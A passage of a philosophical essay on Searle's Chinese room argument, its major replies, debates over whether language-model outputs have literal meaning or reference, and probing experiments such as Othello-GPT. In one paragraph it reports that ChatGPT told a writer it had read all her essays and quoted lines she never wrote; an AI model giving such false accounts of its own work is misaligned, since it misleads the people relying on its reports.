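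Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first, and then a third batch with more rules for choosing which shapes to hand back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the English rules a program. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes, which is all Searle means by "formal". In time, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

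The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way. From the outside, his answers in both languages are equally good. But he knows that someone has burned a hamburger only when the story is in English. With the Chinese stories, he has everything a program could give a computer, and he understands nothing. Searle infers that a computer running the same program doesn't understand the stories either, or at least not because of the program.

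Van Duijn and colleagues object to the choice of Chinese because it presents the mother tongue of 1.3 billion people as unintelligible. The argument would work equally well with any language the man cannot read.

### The argument in premises

In 1984 Searle gave the argument a more general form:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have mental contents.
3. Form by itself is not enough for content.
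4. So programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

"Content" here means what a mental state is about. The belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather, and it is true only if it is raining. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality."

Premise 1 is true of a program on paper, which does nothing. But strong AI is a claim about running programs, and a running computer is a physical machine in which some voltages cause others. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

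Searle already had an answer to this in 1980. He argues that the physical properties of a particular computer can't matter to strong AI, because the same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. That seems fair, but all these machines have something physical in common. In each, one state leads to the next in the same pattern, and a different input would have led to different states. A defender of strong AI can say that this causal pattern gives the states their content.

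Few philosophers deny premise 2, but they disagree about where the contents come from. Searle holds that beliefs have original intentionality, meaning they are about things in their own right, while a written sentence has only derived intentionality, which it gets from the people who interpret it. Daniel Dennett replies that all intentionality is derived. On his view, we ascribe beliefs to people, animals and machines because this helps us predict them, and people have no further kind of intentionality that computers lack.

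Searle can support premise 3 by pointing to formal logic, where the logician lays down symbols and rules and only later says what the symbols stand for. But the symbols in a running machine also have causes and effects, and on many theories of meaning these can give the symbols content. Georges Rey adds that a symbol may well have a meaning even though the rules for handling it don't include that meaning. Searle's main evidence that following rules can't produce content is the room itself, so premise 3 is only as strong as his answers to critics who think he has misdescribed the room.

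### The man and the system

The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the notes he makes as he works.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and converse outdoors. The system would then be inside him, yet he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle says that if the man doesn't understand, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

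This last step is a mistake, because something can be true of a part and false of the whole. A man's heart can weigh 300 grams without the man weighing 300 grams. Jack Copeland, another critic, observes that modules in our brains may solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. John McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) compares the man to Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head to Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that the process does, provided that it meets certain other conditions for understanding.

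Searle considers a version of this in which the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He says the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that is how the Chinese process looks to the man, and McCarthy argues that the man may be a poor judge of it.

Searle has a stronger argument when he says that his opponents assume what they need to prove. Their only reason for crediting the system with understanding is that it has a program and gives good answers, and he made up the example to ask whether that is enough. He adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information, and nobody thinks that stomachs understand. A stomach can't answer questions about a story, but defenders of the systems reply still need to explain which processes understand and which don't,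 with something like McCarthy's "other conditions". The reply therefore shows that the man's ignorance doesn't prove Searle's conclusion, but not that anything in the room understands Chinese.

### Cameras, neurons and other people

According to the robot reply, the room may fail to understand Chinese because it has no contact with the things the words refer to, such as hamburgers, and a computer could understand words if it controlled a body with cameras and limbs. Searle answers that this concedes his main point, that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and only has more symbols to handle. Robot D is somewhat similar, because its harness turns each sensor reading into text.

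Jerry Fodor answered that a man shuffling papers may be the wrong sort of link between a robot's camera and its leg, but that this wouldn't show that every link is wrong. He admitted that nobody knew which links were right. That question is part of the symbol-grounding problem, which is about how symbols come to mean things outside the system.

Another reply is to have the program copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle finds this odd coming from supporters of strong AI, who were supposed to believe we can understand the mind without studying the brain. He then imagines the man opening and closing the valves of a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, he says, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to produce mental states.

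The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that makes Searle's view harder to accept. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron, which Searle operates by radio from his room. Each replacement affects the rest of the brain exactly as the original did, so Otto goes on talking as before. If Searle is right, at some point Otto stops meaning anything by his words, although neither he nor anybody else will ever say that something has changed. Searle could accept this, since he denies that behaviour reveals understanding, but he would have to explain what the lost neurons contributed. He compares understanding to lactation and photosynthesis, but biologists know which substances are responsible for those processes, and nobody can name the corresponding substance for understanding.

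The other minds reply repeats Turing's point that we judge other people by their behaviour and should judge computers the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what we ascribe to others when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He intends the room to show that understanding is more than computation with the right output.

A reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy appeals to evolution. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so if a creature that only computes could behave exactly like one that understands, selection could not have favoured understanding, and why we have it would be a mystery. This argument is weaker than it looks, because selection can favour one way of producing a behaviour simply because it was available. Animals evolved legs, for example, without legs ever having to outcompete wheels. Understanding may be how brains happen to produce good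 conversation, even if something else could produce it too.

### Speed and scale

Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story that produces a conviction without giving good grounds for it. In 1990 Paul and Patricia Churchland parodied the argument with a man who waves a magnet up and down in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is wrong because the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for him to see. Steven Pinker thinks Searle has similarly slowed the computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

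When we picture a man leafing through a book and feel sure that nothing there understands, we are picturing far less computation than a language model does. To produce one token, a model like Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 405 billion parameters. A man who did one of these operations every second and never slept would need 810 billion seconds, or about 26,000 years, for a single token. The sentence "I stopped because someone was in the way" would take him more than 200,000 years.

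This is a good reason to distrust the feeling, but not to adopt the opposite one. Dennett goes further and argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that reacts too slowly will not survive. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems right, at least about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

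### Simulation, duplication and the observer

Searle accuses his opponents of confusing simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a fire does not burn anything down, and a simulated rainstorm does not get anyone wet. In the same way, he sees no reason to suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

For some things, though, the distinction is hard to draw. An artificial heart really pumps blood, and a person with artificial legs really walks. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of a thing is itself a thing of that kind if being that kind of thing depends only on how the parts are organised. Wetness depends on water, so simulated rain isn't wet, but a chess program's move can put a human opponent in checkmate. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or chess, so the examples of fire and rain can't settle the question.

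Copeland uses the distinction between a simulation and the original against Searle. He agrees that a simulation might not understand even if the original does. But for the same reason, we can't conclude from a simulation's lack of understanding that the original lacks it too. Even if the man in the room simulates a neural network and understands nothing, the network itself might still understand.

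In the 1990s Searle added a more radical argument. He said that a thing is a computer only if somebody interprets its states as symbols, so being a computer is not a physical property like mass. With enough ingenuity, someone could interpret the moving molecules in a wall as running WordStar, an early word processor. If computation exists only relative to an observer, it can't be what gives the observer a mind.

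Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland reply that a wall doesn't run WordStar, because a computer must also respond correctly when its input changes. If a typist presses a different key, a different letter appears on the screen. Someone who reads WordStar into the wall has matched one series of molecular movements to one series of program states, and has no reason to expect the match would have held if the typist had pressed another key. As with the computer, robot D's states would have been different if its context had contained "battery 2%" instead of "person detected", whether or not anybody interpreted them.

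Even if Searle is right that a computer manipulates symbols only relative to an observer, it's unclear that this helps him. A computer would then be a physical system with a complicated causal structure that people find convenient to describe in symbols. The Chinese room argument is about symbols, so we can learn much less from it about what causal structures can do.

### Whose reasons are on the slips

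Suppose the man in the room controls the robot in the hospital corridor. A slip arrives from the camera, and he follows the rules and sends out a slip that stops the wheels. A bystander asks, in Chinese, why the robot stopped. The man follows the rules again and passes out a slip that says, in Chinese, "I stopped because someone was in the way."

The man's motivating reason for passing out that slip was that the rules required it and he wanted to do his job. He would have passed out "because my battery was flat" just as readily if the rules had required it. If someone asked him in English to defend the slip, he would point to a page of the rules, and he couldn't mention the person in the corridor because he doesn't know there is a corridor.

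So the reason on the slip isn't the man's. David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, bases a reply to Searle on similar observations. When people outside ask how tall the speaker is or what it had for breakfast, the answers don't reflect the man's height or his breakfast. If they ask the robot in Chinese what it sees, it may say that it sees an old friend, while the man, telephoned in English, complains about seeing the same four walls. And if the robot rampages through Tokyo, the man isn't guilty. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone else, a "virtual" mind with its own beliefs and memories. The man's ignorance of Chinese is then no evidence against that understanding.

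Cole's conclusion is conditional, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that following a procedure could create a disembodied understanding that the person following it never notices. The answers might express the beliefs of a second mind, or nobody's. A novel contains many opinions that are not the printer's, and we don't suppose that the printing press has created someone who holds them.

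Unlike a press, the room can meet one of the two requirements for expressing a reason. The same notes may have led the man both to stop the wheels and to write "someone was in the way", in which case a different camera image would have changed both slips. The sentence would then have the right link to what produced the stop, although nobody in the room could say what that link was.

The other requirement is that a reason produced the stop, which takes an agent that stopped in light of that reason. A bank clerk might post a letter that explains in Finnish why the bank refused a loan, even though she can't read Finnish. The reason in the letter is the bank's, not hers. But other staff at the bank read the application and weighed it, while the room contains only the person following the rules. Anyone who says that the room as a whole had a reason to stop must therefore hold that a system can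 weigh a consideration even though no person in it does. Defenders of the systems reply accept this and point out that no single neuron in a person's head weighs anything either.

### Understanding without consciousness

Searle's 1980 paper is mostly about understanding, but he later described it as showing that a program is not enough for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this restatement. Searle came to believe that a state can be about something only if it is at least potentially conscious. Someone who rejects this can accept that a program might understand Chinese without experiencing that understanding.

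Searle imagines himself as the man in the room, and part of his evidence is that it seems obvious to him that he doesn't understand Chinese. Larry Hauser objects that the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it. But by any ordinary test, the man doesn't understand Chinese, consciously or unconsciously. He can't translate the slips into English, and if someone passed him a note in Chinese saying that the building was on fire, he would look up the reply and stay where he was.

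The whole system does much better than the man on the same tests. It can explain in Chinese what a hamburger is, and if it controls a robot it may be able to fetch one. Once it has passed every test of that kind, we can still deny only that it experiences understanding. If we set consciousness aside, the argument still shows that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which nobody disputed, but it loses most of its force against the system.

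### What philosophers think, and what has changed since 1980

In late 2020, about 1,030 professional philosophers answered a question about the Chinese room in the PhilPapers survey. Of these, 67% accepted or leaned towards the view that the room doesn't understand, 18% said that it does, and 15% gave some other answer. The full question in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* is "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?", so a respondent could have had either the man or the whole room in mind. The question was optional for most of those who answered it, and the survey took place about two years before ChatGPT was released.

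Someone can agree with Searle about the room without accepting his view of machines in general. In the same survey, 3% thought that any AI systems of the time were conscious, but 39% thought that some future ones would be. There is also no consensus on whether the argument is sound. Van Duijn and colleagues describe their field as deeply divided on whether language models understand what they read and write.

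Several recent works ask whether a trained network is the kind of thing Searle described. They disagree partly about what his rule book contains. A note in *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the man as using a look-up table, like the one in Block's machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) shows why a table alone would not be enough. A Chinese interrogator can ask the room to multiply any two numbers, and a finite book cannot list every product, but it can contain a method, with rules for multiplying by repeated addition, adding by carrying, and converting to and from Chinese numerals. Searle says that he could have any formal program you like, which includes a method for multiplying, and he never says that the book is a table.

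*Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) argues that although the man follows explicit rules and a network relies on learned weights, both manipulate symbols without any inherent understanding. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) adds that a model's knowledge doesn't come from its own experience, and takes a finding about arithmetic to show that the network reproduces memorised sequences and hasn't mastered the logic of the operations. That may be true of a particular model and task, but it has to be tested case by case, and it is doubtful as a general account because a model of Llama's size could store so few contexts. Searle's argument also doesn't depend on memorisation, since his man would still not understand Chinese if the book contained a perfect method for every sum.

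Others think the analogy no longer holds. Kim (2026), in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the room persuades us only because we picture a static rule book and an interior that nobody can inspect, and that present systems have neither. The claim about inspection has some support, since researchers can now find and alter a planned rhyme inside a model. The claim about the rule book is more doubtful, because a model's parameters usually stay fixed while it talks to someone. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* grants that Searle's phrase "only a syntax" arguably fitted the programs of 1980, but maintains that language models do connect words to meanings. The Churchlands and Andy Clark argued similarly long before chatbots, agreeing with Searle about programs like Schank's but not about neural networks.

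Searle's answer is easy to predict from his response to the brain simulator reply. The man in the room could be given a printout of the network's parameters and told to multiply and add. He would see whatever the network uses to represent the meaning of "hamburger" only as long lists of numbers, and he would learn nothing about hamburgers. Training therefore doesn't by itself answer Searle's argument. But it does remove one reason the argument was convincing. It was natural to credit all the understanding to the people who wrote Schank's restaurant scripts, but no programmer can claim the same credit for what Llama's parameters do, because training set them.

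Asking a model whether it understands language doesn't help much, because developers train assistants in what to say about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT first said that it understood English words and then, when asked about Searle, agreed that it didn't truly understand meaning.

### The four robots

According to Searle, none of the four robots understands the word "someone", and engineers couldn't change that by improving the program. He does allow that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could understand, so his verdict concerns the robots' programs rather than machines in general.

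Searle's critics have no reason to claim that robot A understands, since it processes no symbols, and few of them would claim that robot C does. Searle remarks that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and he thinks we talk this way because our tools extend our own purposes. The same explanation seems right for C. Its words are linked to its brakes, but any understanding behind them belongs to its builders.

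Robot B is the opposite case. If the systems reply or Cole's version of it succeeds for language models, B may understand "someone was in the way". But understanding a sentence doesn't make it true or make it the speaker's reason for acting, and B's words still have no link to its brakes.

Robot D is the only one in which the same system could both understand the words and issue the command they explain. Searle would compare D to the man in the room with a camera feed, who still doesn't understand the symbols. His critics take seriously the possibility that D understands the words, but they can't yet say that it stopped for a reason, because something might understand every word about the person in the corridor and still not care whether it hit them.

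## Whether a machine's words mean anything

Searle and his critics argue about whether a machine could understand its words, but they usually assume that the machine produces words. If the sounds from robot B's speaker only resemble an English sentence, they can't state a reason, just as gravel that happened to settle into the shape of that sentence couldn't state one.

Robots A and C raise little difficulty, because people wrote their words, and the words mean what those people used them to mean. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) gives this as the usual explanation of why bank letters and automatic station signs have meaning. But nobody wrote the sentences that robots B and D produce, or decided that those sentences should mention a person.

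Words can mean one thing while the person who says them means another. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (Green, 2025) gives the example of a neighbour who nods towards a wolfhound and says "That deerhound is beautiful." She means the wolfhound, but "deerhound" still refers to a different breed. Philosophers distinguish the literal, or linguistic, meaning of the words from speaker meaning, which is what the speaker is trying to get across. A robot's sentence might have linguistic meaning without speaker meaning.

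### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the sentences don't even have literal meaning. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

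Hattiangadi and Schoubye support premise 1 with cases where the same words could say different things. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She has seen a dark shape and thinks it's the animal, but everyone else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment. The others will naturally hear her as saying something true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that she said something false, because she was talking about the animal. If that's right, her intention determines which "bat" she used.

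The meaning of many other words has to be settled in the same way. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true only if the speaker is comparing him with children his age. Robot B's sentence has the same problem, because "the way" could mean the robot's own route or the route of a nurse trying to get past.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even unambiguous words need a speaker's intention to have meaning. Sounds and marks, they say, have no significance of their own, and infinitely many possible languages could use them differently. Conventions give them their meaning in English, but a speaker has to be following those conventions rather than others. In Canada "boot" means footwear, while in Britain it can also mean a car's storage space, and the speaker's intention decides which English she is speaking.

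These intentions needn't be conscious. If they had to be, small children couldn't talk. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit belief as a set of internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary with those of the things. An implicit intention is a connection from such units to behaviour. When Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say "bat", that connection is her intention to talk about the animal.

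The argument for premise 2 is based on how a language model works. The program that splits text into tokens is designed for efficiency, so many tokens are neither words nor meaningful parts of words. It gives a token the same number whatever the token means. The same type of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its numbers as language. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens. If we ask Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and wants to help. The model has only its probabilities for the next token, and random sampling can make its answers inconsistent across runs.

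Some arguments that a machine's words are meaningless are weaker than they look. A language model starts with the same number for "bat" in every sentence, but Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that it then recalculates its representation of each word in light of the surrounding words. "Bank" therefore gets one representation near talk of rivers and another near talk of loans. A model's inconsistent answers are also weak evidence, since people give inconsistent answers on different days without their words losing their meaning.

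The blogger anotherpanacea makes a more general objection in *Denotation Without Answerability*. We can also describe the brain as neurons that fire when they receive enough input from other neurons. That description doesn't mention intentions, yet people have them. If describing a model in terms of tokens shows that its words are meaningless, describing people in terms of neurons should show the same about ours. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the name "Redescription Fallacy" for the closely related mistake of concluding that a model can't capture some mental capacity because it only does statistics or linear algebra.

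This objection defeats any argument that goes straight from "it's only numbers" to "it means nothing". Hattiangadi and Schoubye can partly escape it because they say what an implicit intention would consist of. They can claim that brains contain units that correspond to things and drive speech, and that language models don't. But then premise 2 depends on what is inside the models, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

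#### Why meaningless outputs would still be useful

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also need to explain how people learn things from chatbots. They answer that readers supply the meaning themselves. If an ant crawling over sand left a trail that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", someone who found it would automatically read it as English, even if she knew an ant had made it. She would be treating the trail as if a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz" meaning.

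The same thing happens, they say, when we ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it prints that a bat can. We take "bat" to be the animal because only that reading answers the question, and we form a true belief.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view has the odd consequence that a chatbot never literally says anything false. Stone and Stojnić discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who in 2025 asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It told her that it had read every word and quoted lines she had never written. She caught this by taking its sentences in their ordinary English sense and finding that they weren't true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the sentences were false only on the reading she supplied. But nearly every English speaker would supply the same reading, because the conventions of English favour it, and this makes the ersatz meaning look very much like real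 meaning.

### Words that mean something without the speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić reject premise 1 even for human speakers. Someone who wants to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" instead. She didn't intend to use the word "bat", but she used it, and it means what it usually means.

In their longer example, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means that Mary should receive it at six o'clock. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane and the doctor's watch has stopped, so the nurse gives the medicine to Jane at the wrong time. The nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions, because she was right about what he said, even though he had something else in mind.

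This example seems to conflict with the one about Sita, where we side with the speaker's intention. I think the difference comes from what the intention has to do in each case, but it matters little who is right, because neither example contains a speaker who has no intentions at all. Even if an intention sometimes settles which of two meanings a word has, a word without that intention might just be ambiguous rather than meaningless. The general argument about possible languages supports premise 1 better. But although it shows that somebody's intentions must lie behind the conventions of English, it doesn't obviously show that they must be the intentions of whoever produced this particular sentence.

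#### Chains of use

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head, a view called externalism. On Kripke's account, people give a thing a name, others learn the name from them, and this chain of uses links later speakers to the thing, however little they know about it.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply to language models the view that what a word refers to depends on its history. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His word refers to Peano because its history leads back to Peano. If ants traced the same sentence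 in the sand, their trail would have no such history.

The text that a model learns from does have such a history. The objection that a model has only been trained on strings of symbols leaves out the fact that those strings came from people who were talking about the world. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, and whether it would need at least an implicit intention to use words as that community does.

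Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark breaks the chain of uses that connects the name to the emperor. Koch (2025) argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a model doesn't need this intention because its developers design it to keep using words as its training text does. People need it, in Koch's view, because they might always start using a name differently.

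Koch claims that models apply words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Green objects that models represent words as positions in a mathematical space, which people may not do, and that they can't look at a beach ball and call it red. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that he was comparing what names refer to, not how people and machines process them. That seems right, because a chain of use doesn't require everyone along it to have the same kind of brain or to be able to recognise the thing named.

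Green's other complaint matters more here, because the robot's sentence doesn't contain a name. Koch's argument covers names and words for kinds of thing, but "someone" doesn't stand for any particular object that a person could have pointed to and named. Green thinks a simpler account explains the meaning of every word. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words as part of a language and its grammar. A person who knows a little Swahili grammar can say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "The dog barks", but she has still produced a Swahili sentence with that meaning. Language models are very sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings.

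Koch replies that a phatic act itself requires an intention. If a speaker coughs and it happens to sound like "go", she hasn't said "go". But a cough isn't sensitive to grammar either, so Green could exclude it without mentioning intentions. Their real disagreement is over whether sensitivity to grammar is enough to make something language, and I don't think the cough example settles it.

Chains of use also raise a practical worry, because a model has read about millions of people called Muhammad. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) defends a version of externalism on which a system's term can refer to the main causal source of the information the system was given in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if the main source for "Muhammad" is a famous boxer, a model telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. Green responds to a similar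 case by saying that the name is ambiguous and the context usually settles which person it refers to. We say the same about a human clerk who has two customers called Muhammad, so this problem isn't special to machines.

#### Meaning that belongs to the language

Grindrod thinks people often go wrong by asking whether a model has the kind of meaning that thoughts have. He doubts that it does. But the question is about language, and he argues that words can depend on an existing linguistic system for their meaning in a way that thoughts can't. He therefore thinks we should test models against theories of how words get their meaning.

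Grindrod uses two theories of meaning. Gareth Evans distinguished people who sustain the practice of using a name, because they know the thing it names, from people who merely take part in that practice. A porter who has only read a patient's name on a list can still use it. Grindrod puts models in the porter's position, able to use a name but not to sustain the practice. In Ruth Millikan's theory, a word's meaning depends on its function, which is roughly what the word has done in the past that explains why speakers keep reproducing it. This theory covers words like "someone" much better than a theory of naming does.

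Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the more cautious idea that a model's sentences may get their meaning from the people whose writing it learned from. A library book similarly gets its meaning from its author, not from the paper or the printing press.

Comparing a language model to a photocopier is difficult because the model composes new sentences, while a photocopier reproduces a whole text. Lederman and Mahowald consider a very simple program that picks single words at random from human writing. Each word is a copy of a meaningful one, but they don't think a sentence formed this way by chance would mean anything as a whole, just as a sand dune in the shape of a sentence wouldn't. They argue that a language model is different because its output depends on whether the text it learned from was intelligible.

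Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this dependence. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English and produces text with the same statistics, but whose words mean wildly different things. A model trained on that text would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English and produce the same strings. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility.

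I think this test changes the wrong thing. The strings would still be intelligible in that community, but they would mean something else. An externalist would expect that, since Putnam argued that people on two planets could have all the same beliefs about "water" while the word referred to different liquids. It also doesn't matter much that the model responds to intelligibility only through statistics, since a photocopier responds only to light and dark and its copies still have meaning.

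A name that no human gave is a harder case for the library view. Suppose robot D starts calling a squeaky trolley "Gerald" without anyone suggesting it, and later says "Gerald was in the way". No author ever used that name for that trolley, so there is no earlier meaning to copy. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem, and they take it as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions of their own. The problem doesn't arise for "someone was in the way", which contains only old words in a familiar arrangement.

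### Symbols, octopuses and cameras

Even if the robot's words inherit a meaning, the robot may not understand it. Stevan Harnad raised a version of this worry in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would look up one set of unknown shapes and find another, and could go on like this forever. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect to things without relying on other symbols. He proposed that a system should learn to categorize what it senses, so that it could recognize horses and stripes by sight. It could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

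In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that text alone can't supply meaning. They imagine two people, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

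The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus can only reply with something vague and encouraging, because it has no idea what a coconut is. Finally, A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" to anything.

Bender and Koller's octopus example has turned out to be a poor prediction of what text-trained systems can do. A current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears because it was trained on far more text about them than two islanders would write. Bender and Koller can still say that it doesn't know what a bear is, but a word can refer to a thing even if the speaker doesn't know what that thing is. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and "elm" still meant elms when he said it. The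 octopus example is therefore a better argument about what the system understands than about what its messages mean.

Mandelkern and Linzen describe a case that tempts us to the opposite conclusion. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen of text that he can answer with his thoughts. In time he sends messages like "Get me out of here!" Most of us would say that Izzy has joined our community of speakers and that his words refer to things he has never encountered, though he has had no more contact with coconuts than the octopus has. I suspect we are more generous to Izzy than to the octopus because he is human and we assume he wants to get out.

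#### What a robot's cameras add

Robot D's model receives the camera's images converted to text, while other robots feed the images directly into the network. Either way, Searle would say that the camera only delivers more symbols.

The camera does change how the sentence depends on the corridor. Robot B gets the word "someone" from a long history of people talking about people, which doesn't indicate whether there is a person in front of it now. In robot D, the man in the corridor can cause the word to appear, and an empty corridor can cause a different sentence. For anotherpanacea, this is the important difference. A model with a camera or a database can be part of a larger system that things in the world can correct, whereas a model on its own can rearrange what it has read into claims that nothing confirms.

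But a camera wouldn't be enough to give the word its meaning. Suppose D's detector, like C's, goes off for coats on stands. If "someone" meant whatever sets off the detector, it would mean "a person or a coat", and D would be right even when a coat set it off. We want to call that a mistake, and we can, because D took the word from English, where it means a person. The word's history determines what the sentence claims, and the camera gives the robot some chance of claiming it only when it's true.

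### What the board-game experiments found

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens go with which. Researchers have tested a similar claim with games, where they know exactly what the text is about.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of many discs, which keep changing. The network received only lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games, with no board or rules. Each square a player could choose had its own token, and the network learned to predict the next token.

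After training, the network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99.9% of the time. It hadn't simply memorised games. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, the network still almost never predicted an illegal move in those games.

The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT. They used a probe, a small network trained to read some fact from another network's internal activity. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white, and at best it was wrong for about 1.7% of squares. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, it was wrong for about a quarter of them.

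A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, so the researchers also adjusted the network's internal activity. They left the list of moves unchanged and adjusted the activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that no legal game could reach and that couldn't have appeared in training.

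Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) found that a much simpler probe works almost perfectly if it looks for "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white. They could change a disc's colour in the network's representation of the board by adding a single pattern to the network's activity. Adam Karvonen (2024) found a representation of the board in a network that had learned chess from the written moves of real games.

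Other networks have done less well. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained some on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always gave a possible next turn, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from their outputs contained streets that don't exist. The routes also often failed when the researchers forced a detour. A network can therefore predict text very well even with a poor picture of what the text describes.

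Still, the Othello results count against premise 2. Othello-GPT has internal units that correspond to squares on the board, and the states of these units vary with the discs and drive the model's output. This is very close to how Hattiangadi and Schoubye described an implicit belief and an implicit intention. So a network trained only to predict tokens may represent more than tokens. The results don't settle whether a chatbot represents corridors and people as cleanly, since an Othello board is tiny and language is about almost everything.

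They could reply that a matching structure isn't yet a meaning, a point they make about the word "and". Some philosophers think such words get their meaning from their role in reasoning, an idea Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have used to defend language models. But an electrical circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on follows the same pattern as "and" without saying anything. Similarly, the states inside Othello-GPT would fit any other game with the same structure, perhaps one played with cups that people turn over. Nothing inside the network makes the states about discs. If they are about Othello, it's probably because the lists of moves came from Othello, so their meaning would again depend on the history of the symbols.

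When the network outputs a square, it also isn't claiming that the move is legal or recommending it. None of the experiments looked for an intention to communicate.

### Stating a reason and meaning it

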